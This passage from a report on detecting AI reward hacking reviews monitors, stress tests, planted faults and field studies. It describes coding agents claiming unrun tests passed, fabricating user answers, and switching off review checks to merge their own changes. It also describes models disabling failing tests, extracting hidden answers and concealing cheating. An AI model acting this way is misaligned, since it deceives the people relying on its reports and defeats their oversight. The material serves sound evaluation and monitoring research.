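| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The overall figures mostly describe short, fairly easy cases. Nearly three-quarters of the cases come from two datasets. In one of these, School of Reward Hacks, the task description includes the measure that the model can exploit, so a detector can use the description to work out where to look. A typical task is to write a recommendation letter, with a note that positive words count towards the score.

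MALT and TRACE contain long transcripts of agents using tools, so they are closer to the work of a support assistant that looks up orders and issues refunds. On these two datasets, the four strongest detectors in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other datasets, and their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano did better on these two than on the others. The datasets differ in transcript length, task type, type of gaming and labelling method, so the comparison can't show which of these causes the drop.

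A detector's accuracy also depends on what it reads. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUROC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. On a different sample, the same change lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. A published accuracy figure therefore applies only to the model and kind of input tested.

To test performance on unfamiliar sources, Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of the datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but the results varied widely between datasets. AUROC rose from 0.745 to 0.984 on one dataset and fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks. When trained on cases from all six datasets, the detector reached 0.997 on new cases from the same datasets, which is weak evidence of how it would perform on others. Training also made the detector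 much more confident in some of its mistakes, which is a problem if its output is read as a probability.

### Attempts and successes

People who label transcripts have to decide whether a failed attempt to game the score counts as gaming. For example, a coding agent might delete a test that its program fails. The agent gets credit for a broken program if the remaining tests pass, but gets nothing if another test still fails.

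*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded attempted shortcuts and successful exploits separately in 173,561 runs of Qwen3-8B on programming problems. A judge model marked a run as an attempted shortcut if the final files showed that the agent had tampered with tests, hard-coded the expected outputs or otherwise bypassed the check. An attempted shortcut counted as a successful exploit if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. A second judge model gave the same shortcut label as the first in 95.9% of the 107,035 runs it checked.

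The researchers trained seven kinds of monitor on each label. They compared the monitors on problems where the agent could edit the tests, ranking runs on the same problem against each other. Monitors trained on attempts detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.998, while those trained on successes scored 0.133 to 0.650 on the same task. Most of the monitors trained on successes did worse than guessing because they tended to rate honest work as more suspicious than a shortcut.

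The label counts may explain this. Only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in the training data for these problems succeeded, so training a monitor on success meant labelling 97% of the shortcuts as clean. The monitor could then learn to treat tampering with tests as a sign of honest work. When the agent couldn't edit the tests, 79% of attempts succeeded, and the choice of label mattered much less.

Which label is better depends on its use, though. Monitors trained on attempts had an AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.82 at identifying successful exploits. In customer support, an assistant might tell a customer that nothing more can be done, and the customer might insist and reach a human anyway. Because the assistant gained nothing, a company should leave this case out when measuring how much of its score is false, but count it when trying to train the habit away.

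The best monitor Jiang and colleagues tested that doesn't run the language model a second time combines the agent's internal activity with simple features of the final files. It caught 99% of the shortcuts with a 1% false alarm rate and took about 8 milliseconds per run.

A monitor that is accurate on a labelled set can lose that accuracy once it is used in training. When the researchers turned a monitor based on word frequencies into a penalty, its AUROC on the passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. The agent was still taking shortcuts but had mostly stopped writing comments in the code. With a strong enough penalty, the monitors that read internal activity were much more robust and cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. This result may not carry over to other tasks, because real monitors were less robust than artificial ones with random errors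 in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

### Changing the form and keeping the content

A detector can also test the score itself by rewriting an answer and scoring it again, which is called an evaluator stress test. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) make five versions that change only the layout, then five that keep the layout but reword or condense the content. The detector raises an alarm if the score depends much more on layout than on content.

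One of their examples is a repetitive summary made up of headings and bullet points. The AI judge gave it 8.2 out of 10, but people gave it 5.1. Changing the layout lowered the score by an average of 0.31, while rewording the content raised it by 0.12. A clear, concise summary got 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people. Changing its layout cost it 0.08, and rewording cost it 0.15. The detector computes

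G = (loss from new layout) / (loss from new layout + loss from new content)

and flags an answer when G is above 0.6. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The good summary gets 0.08 / 0.23, or about 0.35, and passes. The repetitive one gets 0.31 / (0.31 − 0.12), or about 1.6, so the detector flags it.

G is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but it can fall outside that range when rewording raises the score, as it did for the repetitive summary. If the new layout had lowered that summary's score by only 0.10, the denominator would have been −0.02 and G would have been −5. The detector would then have passed an answer whose score benefited from its layout but not from its wording. The content versions are also a weak test, because an automatic check requires them to keep roughly the same meaning. Removing a key fact would show more directly whether the judge responds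 to substance.

The researchers combine the stress test with two other detectors, one for a falling correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and one for correct answers with invalid reasoning. On 1,200 answers that people had labelled, they report that 74.2% of the alarms were right and that the combination caught 78.6% of the gamed answers. However, these figures are identical to the best of the eight results for individual tasks and judges. The unweighted averages of the eight are about 72% and 76%, and a separate table for the full combination gives 71.7% and 75.2%.

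The false alarm rate was 6.2%. It rose to 18.3% when the software couldn't confirm that a new layout had preserved the meaning, and fell to 4.2% when such cases were sent to a human. The whole procedure increased the computation used in training by about 2% and required roughly 25 minutes of human checking for a run with ten checkpoints.

Stress tests work only if the gaming depends on form. The stress test alone caught 76% of cases when the gaming depended on layout, but only 11–18% of cases involving confident fabrications, flattery and invented citations. The correlation tracker caught 67–71% of the cases in this second group. An AI judge that accepted a false claim in a paragraph will probably still accept it as a bullet point. The support assistant's polite paragraph about delivery times would probably also keep its score if the layout changed.

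Akter and colleagues also report results for reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots, where 78.4% of alarms were correct and the detection rate was 81.7%. These figures are poor evidence for stress tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the same two figures for the same number of expert-labelled episodes, 2,156, but attributes them to six detectors, none of which is a stress test. At least two of the six need the true reward, which a support company can't observe.

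The earlier version also analyses 13,091 episodes that no expert had labelled. It counts an episode as gamed if at least three of the six detectors agree. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular and calculate accuracy only on the expert-labelled episodes.

### Breaking the environment on purpose

Labelled transcripts contain whichever examples of gaming someone happened to collect. When researchers plant a fault, they choose what goes wrong and when, so they know the right answer without asking a reviewer.

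*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied AI agents that write a program for a task, improve it over several rounds and then leave it to run alone. The agents also had to write checks that would raise an alarm if an assumption behind the program's rules stopped holding. The researchers then changed the environment while keeping the task possible. They counted a failure when a program kept less than half of its original performance, and a miss when its checks raised an alarm in fewer than half of the test episodes.

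For comparison, they ran a general monitor that learns the normal range of many recorded statistics from 20 ordinary episodes. The figures below are for programs written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Harmless changes are those that left the program working.

| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Own checks' alarms on harmless changes | Missed by general monitor | General monitor's alarms on harmless changes |
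|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 23% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 8% | 18% | 58% |
| Adding and removing servers | 25 | 64% | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld (daily report from apps) | 28 | 89% | 0% | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 32% | 0% | 100% |

In four of the five tasks, the programs' own checks missed at least half of the failures. The general monitor missed far fewer in three of those tasks, but it raised alarms on almost any change, including harmless ones. A much simpler rule, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number, did better than either. It missed 7–9% of the failures in the two arcade games and the server task, and raised alarms on at most 11% of the harmless changes. The rule requires someone to observe success, which wasn't possible in AppWorld and often isn't in customer support.

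The samples are small, and five of the environment changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures in the wider study. AppWorld is the only case where the researchers can be reasonably confident that the true share of missed failures is above half.

A check can stay silent during a fault if the fault prevents the event it tests. In Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one again. The check had nothing to test, so it raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero.

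This suggests a way to use silence as a signal. A clear example is a check that used to record many confirmations an hour and now records none. An alarm based on how often events contradicted each check missed 61% of the Seaquest failures, even when the researchers compared the counts with normal episodes. When they also tracked how often events confirmed each check, the alarm missed 15%, with false alarms on about 4% of unchanged episodes.

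The researchers chose those settings on the same data. The method missed 11–20% of failures on other groups of Codex programs and 48% on programs by six other models. It also raised alarms on 10–33% of harmless changes. This is still unusually direct evidence that counting active signals can reveal a hidden failure. However, none of these programs was gaming a score, and a system that games its score might leave the confirmations intact.

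Better instructions helped Codex but not every agent. Outside AppWorld, the standard instructions didn't mention that the program would run alone or that an alarm would call its author back. When the researchers added that only a broken check would call the author back, the share of failures that Codex's checks missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. Three open models still missed 84–100% of their failures in AppWorld. Asking for as much coverage as possible backfired because the checks raised alarms on 99.8% of unchanged Seaquest episodes.

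### Testing whether a silent monitor works

Planted faults can also test the support company's seven silent warnings. The company could write test chats in which the assistant abandons a customer in a way that each warning should catch, and send them through the live monitoring system. The warnings' silence on real chats is evidence about the assistant only if they fire on these test chats.

A few test chats are enough to find a dead sensor, but measuring a detection rate takes more. If a warning catches all of 20 planted cases, the company can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of cases like them. With 60 out of 60, the lower limit rises to 95%. The company should keep the planted chats out of the quality score and the training data, or the assistant may learn to handle those chats specifically.

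Someone who has not seen the monitor should write the faults. In Seaquest, the programs' checks missed 39% of the failures from nine changes that Cao and colleagues wrote themselves, and 59% of the failures from changes written in isolated sessions without access to the programs or their results. The two groups of changes may also have differed in difficulty, but a company that tests its warnings on examples it chose itself can expect to overestimate how well they work.

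Planting something good in a transcript can expose a monitor that never stops raising alarms. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* examined a monitor that estimated how frustrated a human developer would be in a coding agent's place. In five runs, its triggers fired on 39–83% of the agent's actions. The paper's original version explained this by saying that agents show no sign of recovering from difficulty.

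A later correction withdrew that explanation. None of the monitor's eight rules could lower the frustration reading, and the code that should have let it fade over time never ran, so the language suggesting recovery in 21 of the 218 steps couldn't affect it. Testing the monitor on a planted run of successes, which should have lowered the reading, would have revealed the fault before anyone drew conclusions about the agents.

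### When fewer interventions improve the work

Even a working monitor doesn't show whether a falling intervention rate is bad. *Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where cutting interventions improved the results. The paper's controller can override an AI agent in simulated tasks with tools and a user. At each decision point, the controller chooses whether the agent should ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one.

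The intervention rate is the share of decision points, not of tasks or customers, at which the controller overrode the agent. When the controller stayed active throughout, the rate was 93% and the benchmark score was 0.071 lower than when the agent worked alone. The researchers then added a rule that returned control to the agent once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. The intervention rate dropped to 23%, and the score was 0.034 higher than when the agent worked alone. For scale, the agent with the controller scored about 0.45 in a related comparison.

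Across nine decision rules, the correlation between intervention rate and performance was −0.77. The rules differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that frequency alone made the difference. A more informative test changed only the number of repeated proposals required before the controller handed back control:

| Repeated proposals | Intervention rate, familiar tasks | Change in score | Intervention rate, new tasks | Change in score |
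|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | +0.038 | 9.6% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 19.2% | +0.036 | 20.1% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 30.8% | +0.035 | 31.6% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 43.9% | +0.012 | 41.8% | −0.007 |

More interventions brought less benefit, especially on new tasks. A few still seemed to improve the score compared with the agent alone. The uncertainty for new tasks is large, and the researchers couldn't show that their controller did better than a fixed schedule of actions with a similar intervention rate.

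The agent with the controller scored higher, but it also made more critical errors than the agent alone wherever the researchers reported these separately. A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. Any task that contains one scores zero, but gains on other tasks more than made up for this. Liu and colleagues state that theirs is not a safety result.

For the support company, the closest parallel is the assistant that stops escalating cases it could have solved. The comparison is loose because a controller that often chooses badly is a poor stand-in for an experienced human agent.

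### Disagreement about when help is needed

To separate needless interventions from necessary ones, someone has to decide which cases needed help, and that can be hard. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, three annotators with the same written instructions read the same 56 actions by a coding agent and marked where someone should have stepped in. They flagged 6, 8 and 15 actions. No action was on all three lists, and only six were on two.

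Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.047 for the location of the interventions. The best pair of annotators agreed moderately, while another pair agreed less often than chance would predict. One annotator had flagged 53 of the 56 actions on a first attempt, and the author discarded it and clarified the instructions.

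This gives any estimate of need a wide margin of error. The annotators' counts correspond to need shares of 11%, 14% and 27%. If a company had an intervention rate of 8%, all of it on cases that needed help, its response share would be 75% by the lowest count and 30% by the highest. That gap is nearly as large as the one between the improved assistant and the avoiding one in the earlier example.

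The evidence comes from a single run. Reviewers would probably agree more often if they answered a coarser question about a whole chat. A company can also reduce the problem by having the same people read old and new cases in random order, without knowing which are which. A strict reviewer then inflates both estimates of need, so the change between them is more reliable than either estimate.

The difficulty remains with AI judges. Two identical setups of the same Claude judge flagged 6 and 13 of the 56 actions for one type of intervention. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, flagged none.

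### Rare gaming and unfamiliar gaming

Test sets usually contain far more gaming than ordinary work does. In HACKTRACE, the agent was instructed to make the tests pass by any means necessary. When it couldn't edit the tests, it was also told that printing the expected outputs would count as success. About a fifth of the runs contained a shortcut, compared with about 1% when the instructions were neutral and the agent couldn't edit the tests. If the best monitor kept its false-positive and false-negative rates of 1%, about 96% of its alarms would be right in the first setting but only half would be right with neutral instructions and protected tests.

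A test set also covers only the kinds of gaming that its makers knew about. RH-Detect sorts gaming into six categories, from flattery to tampering with the grading program, none of which describes an assistant that stops handing over cases it can't solve. A high score on RH-Detect therefore doesn't show whether a detector can recognise the 110 abandoned customers.

The support company could build its own labelled set from its audits, but this takes a lot of reading. To estimate a detection rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 60 abandoned customers. If the assistant is avoiding escalation, as in the earlier example of 120 misses among 920 untouched cases, reviewers would have to read about 470 untouched cases to find that many. If the assistant has improved and only 20 of the 920 are misses, they would have to read about 2,800, or three weeks' worth. Planting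 chats takes much less work, but the company can plant only the kinds of gaming that someone has already thought of.

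## What has been observed in deployed AI systems

Researchers have to look for gaming in the records that deployed AI systems leave, because in ordinary use nobody plants faults or keeps an answer key. Much of this evidence comes from coding agents, which log nearly everything they do.

### Misconduct in real coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study, covers 8,600 sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents. Some sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's internal work. Transluce looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it gives the user a better picture of the work than its logs support, such as by reporting that tests passed when it never ran them. It evades monitoring when it weakens or skips a check on the work without the user's permission.

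| | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case of overselling, an agent asked the user questions through a broken tool, which returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

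One case of monitor evasion is a clear example of intervention avoidance. An agent was working on a project that accepted changes only after a reviewer had approved them and an automated check had passed. The agent switched off both requirements, merged its own change, and switched them back on. No reviewer had a chance to step in, and a count of rejected changes would have shown nothing unusual.

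A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each transcript against a detailed rubric. Transluce refined the rubrics on 100 random sessions, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and had a second model argue against every severe verdict. Transluce gives no error rates for the finished judge, which matter a lot because severe cases are so rare. If the judge detected 80% of severe cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other sessions, a measured rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of about 1.1%. If it detected the same 80% but had no false alarms, the true rate would be about 2.4%.

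The judge found severe monitor evasion in at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, which suggests that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of sessions. False alarms may be more common in the public sessions, if those contain more rules that an agent could appear to break.

The 1.9% also doesn't reflect a typical user's experience, because one person's sessions, which had explicit review rules, supplied 41 of the severe evasion cases, or almost half. Without those cases the rate would be roughly 1.1%. But a rate over all sessions understates how often agents evade the checks that exist, because a session with no review step can't contain monitor evasion.

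The mix of tasks can also affect measured rates. Overselling appeared in 34.5% of SWE-chat sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.4% of those with Opus 4.7. The lower rate may not reflect an improvement, because it rests on 46 sessions and people used the models for different work. Transluce warns against comparing models this way.

The study also doesn't measure code quality. The rubric counts a bypassed check even if the agent disclosed the bypass and the check was faulty. Without the full codebase, Transluce often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. It also found omissions, such as never starting a required review, harder to detect than false statements. The support assistant's failures with the 110 customers it abandoned were mostly omissions.

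### Cheating on capability tests

Capability tests give reviewers more to check against, because each task usually has an intended solution. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old test logs for cheating. As with reward hacking, CAISI's *Background* page defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, not the model's.

CAISI found few successful cases of cheating on most evaluations. OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 software repair tasks with code that satisfied the tests without fixing the problem. In one, it disabled the check that was failing. Another OpenAI model, o3, passed two tasks by looking up a later version of the code. Cheating would have raised o4-mini's score on this evaluation by about one percentage point.

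Failed attempts at gaming were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one of 40 hacking challenges, and none succeeded. Successful gaming occurred mostly in badly designed tasks. On a test of known software vulnerabilities, several models exploited the same loopholes. For example, they flooded a server with data until it crashed instead of using the vulnerability. Someone looking for gaming could therefore start with the cases on which several systems score surprisingly well.

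CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a detector in which three language models read each transcript and rate their confidence that it contains cheating from 1 to 10. An average of at least 5 counts as a detection. People then confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported. This removes most false alarms from the published counts, but it can't recover cases that the models missed.

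The team deliberately let early versions of the tool raise many false alarms, preferring to narrow the criteria later. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution, and clearer task rules also reduced false alarms. A support company could similarly give its judge the refund policy so that it doesn't mistake a correct refusal for an evasion.

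CAISI's logs come from models that are now old. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports newer results in which every model attempted to cheat on AISI's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI checked its automated monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

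When asked, the models didn't reliably report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. Ganesan could spot loopholes by reading his agents' notes, but AISI's results suggest that a detector shouldn't depend on such notes.

### One model, three scores

A few cheated tasks can matter far more than one would expect from CAISI's counts. METR (2026), which tests AI capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

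The result depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first method assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and the third gives it full credit for them. The second method excludes the attempts, which left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. As a result, the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Any cheating that METR missed would tend to inflate all three figures.

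An average over many similar cases is less sensitive to how abandoned cases are counted. In the running example, the gaming assistant solves 800 of 1,000 cases, escalates 90 and abandons 110. Its success rate is 80% if the abandoned cases count as failures, 90% if the company leaves them out, and 91% if they count as successes. The choice is still important, but its effect is much smaller than the 24-fold difference above.

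METR considered none of its three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those results and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR also found the visible misconduct partly reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. If a future model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but it means the number of observed incidents is hard to use as a warning sign, since a low number could reflect either good behaviour or concealment. METR thinks that telling the two apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

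### When users stop checking

A company usually has intervention rates long before it has counts of confirmed gaming, but these rates are hard to interpret. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, users can intervene by refusing permission for an action or by interrupting the agent while it works.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study from February 2026. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work) to 9%. Oversight would therefore appear to fall with experience if measured only by permission checks, and to rise if measured only by interruptions.

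Part of the conflict may come from the denominator. Suppose a turn has 5 actions when a user approves each one and 20 when the agent runs freely. Interrupting 5% of the short turns means one interruption per 100 actions, and interrupting 9% of the long turns means one per 222. The rate per turn nearly doubles even though the rate per action falls by more than half.

Experienced users may check fewer actions because the agent needs less correction, because they have become careless, or because they use it for different work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reprinted by the Greek Courier, adds that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have changed a setting that didn't suit them. People who stay for hundreds of sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent works well.

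The population of users was also changing. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and notes that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. An intervention rate from April is therefore based on partly different people and projects than one from October.

### Measuring the response directly

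Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring the response share. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Every tester received one dangerous command, so the need to refuse was the same throughout. The drop in refusals must therefore come from testers becoming less likely to refuse when they should, unless those who reached 50 prompts were careless from the start. In a real project, refusals would fall whether the agent improved or its reviewers tired, so someone monitoring refusals could mistake fatigue for an improvement in the agent.

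The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a real developer would. Anthropic also published the study to promote an automatic check that replaces most of the prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic doesn't say how often it blocks safe commands.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they review some decisions more carefully than others. If a company combined both kinds of approval into one intervention rate, that rate could fall just because the agent presented fewer plans.

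Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions is weaker evidence. Among the sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, and a language model graded the harm. A gap could also arise solely because the safety system flags more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other.

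### Miles between disengagements

Self-driving cars have a much longer public record of interventions. Companies that test them in California must report disengagements, which California DMV (2026) describes as incidents in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or other concerns. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

The usual summary of California's disengagement reports is miles driven per disengagement. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) gives Waymo's figure as 11,000, up from 5,600 in the previous report. In 2019 Waymo reached 13,219 and its rival Cruise reported 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). Both results were good, but companies in the industry had begun to question the value of the data.

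Miles per disengagement can also get worse. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, points out that the figure for the delivery-robot developer Nuro fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, Nuro's 157,561 miles in 2025 would have produced about 77 disengagements, but it reported 244, a difference too large to be explained by chance. The group treats the drop as a reason to doubt a new Uber and Lucid project.

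More disengagements could mean that the software had become worse, that Nuro had told its drivers to take over sooner, or that it had moved its tests to harder roads. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

The choice of roads can greatly change a self-driving car's average distance between disengagements. Suppose a car has one disengagement every 1,000 miles in the city and one every 10,000 miles on the motorway. If it drives 50,000 miles on each, it has 55 disengagements, or one every 1,818 miles. If it drives 90% of the same 100,000 miles on the motorway, it has 19, or one every 5,263 miles. The average distance nearly triples with no change in the software.

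Robohub calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams report different things. The companies collect the data themselves, and a driver who waits a few seconds longer before taking over can keep an event off the record. According to RV Travel's *Self-driving vehicles log 9 million miles in a year on California roads*, regulators stress that the reports are meant for transparency, not for ranking companies. Telling the explanations apart would require figures by road type and an independent review of some drives in which nobody took over.

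### Customers who never reach a person

The same question applies to support chatbots when companies praise them for keeping customers away from human staff. The bank trial by Stoianov and colleagues is unusually helpful because it assigned customers to the old and new bots at random, so a change in the mix of customers is unlikely to explain the fall in handovers.

Repeat contacts also fell. That figure would miss any customers who gave up for good, but the experts also found fewer errors, so the most plausible explanation is that the new bot solved more problems itself and customers needed less further help.

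Most companies launch a bot for everyone at once and compare this month with last month. A fall in handovers then has at least three possible explanations, and more if the help pages or phone menu changed at the same time. Keeping even 5% of customers on the old system for a few weeks would give the company a comparison group.

### Twice the output, the same share of reverts

Flat rates can be as hard to interpret as falling ones. In July 2026, He and colleagues (unrelated to He's market simulation) reported that the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that people authored had reached 2.09 times its baseline, while merge and revert rates stayed flat. Colleagues normally review a pull request before merging it, and a revert undoes a merged change.

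Flat rates make it unlikely that the extra changes were obviously broken, because reviewers would probably have rejected more of them or people would have had to revert more of them after merging. But flat rates don't show that quality held steady, and a flat revert rate at twice the volume still means about twice as many reverts.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 merged changes are bad and that people notice and revert 80% of the bad ones. The revert rate is 4%, and 10 bad changes remain. Now suppose there are 2,090 changes, so people have less time for each one. If 10% are bad and people catch only 40% of them, the revert rate is still 4%, but about 125 bad changes remain, compared with about 21 if quality and attention had stayed the same. The merge rate could also stay flat if tired reviewers approved changes that they would once have sent back.

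*Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale* (Kryzhanouski, 2025) describes how Rork, a company whose AI builds mobile apps, tried to judge quality by how often users reverted to an earlier version of their app. Some users accepted mediocre results without reverting, while others reverted over small cosmetic flaws. The company concluded that reverts could indicate failure but not success.

Pull request counts are also easy to inflate by splitting one change into two. To find out whether doubled output was worth having, a company would need to sample merged changes from before and after the increase, hide the dates, and have engineers judge what each one contributed.

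### A system that rewrote its own instructions

An automated optimiser can find weaknesses in a score faster than a team of tired reviewers would. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that Wahi ran for several months, mainly to review contracts and compliance documents. The system repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. Wahi lists eleven ways the scores misled the system.

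In early tests, the agents could read files from previous runs, which contained the expected answers. In one set, they passed all 47 cases with access to these files and 68.1% with the same instructions but no access. Across six sets of cases, the cheating runs always scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

One faulty test case exposed the cheating because its answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, which no honest reviewer would do. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each set, so that a perfect score triggers an audit. This check takes little effort and has few obvious sources of false alarms. It should catch any agent that copies the answer key, but not one that games the judge in other ways.

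In one case, the judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimiser instructed the agent to begin every explanation with them. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same. Comparing the reasoning score with a second measure, such as precision, would have revealed the problem immediately.

An early version also produced a signal collapse when the optimiser deleted the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The scoring software could no longer read the judge's replies and recorded a 3 for everything. Human ratings were close enough to 3 that the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system kept the broken judge. A simple check that the judge's ratings still varied would have caught this.

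The reference answers were sometimes wrong because a software fault turned some human verdicts of "violation" into "no violation". The agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. An independent check that used the same faulty labels would have approved the change.

### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's remedy gives simple, fixed rules more authority than the AI reviewer. The software first checks that a proposed change adds only a few examples and edits, doesn't tell the agent to read files or run commands, and leaves the output in a readable format. A language model then reviews the wording, but it can't approve a change that failed these checks. Finally, the software reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

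Wahi counts 13 changes that were rejected or reversed in about 50 rounds, six because the pass rate dropped. He describes each as a bad change that the rules prevented, but the list includes the deleted instructions, which, according to the same paper, only a human audit caught. He also doesn't report whether any of the rejected changes would have been improvements, so the 13 cases don't give a false alarm rate.

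The last check has a further weakness, because it relies on the same score that the system is optimizing. The keyword trick would pass it easily. Wahi therefore sets some cases aside and checks whether the pass rate on them rises too. In his largest set, it rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 cases set aside. He considers this good evidence of real improvement, but the 10.5-point rise is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one case.

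Attempts to improve the judge had mixed results. Four rounds of rewriting its instructions for rating code brought no lasting gain. Asking for the reasons before the rating, instead of after it, then raised the number of exact matches with the reference ratings to 28 of 54, compared with 23 in the previous round and 25 with the original instructions. For 39 of the 54 codebases, the reference rating came from another language model that Wahi's team had tuned to human ratings, so part of the gain may reflect closer agreement between two models.

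## What hospitals and schools show

American states have published scores for hospitals and schools for decades, and the scores have affected surgeons' reputations and teachers' jobs. Researchers could often measure outcomes that the scores left out, such as deaths among patients who never had an operation, or pupils' results on a second test. In the hospital records, intervention avoidance is literal, because doctors may steer some patients away from heart procedures.

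### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both kinds of figures that November. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that hospitals wouldn't look bad just for taking hard cases.

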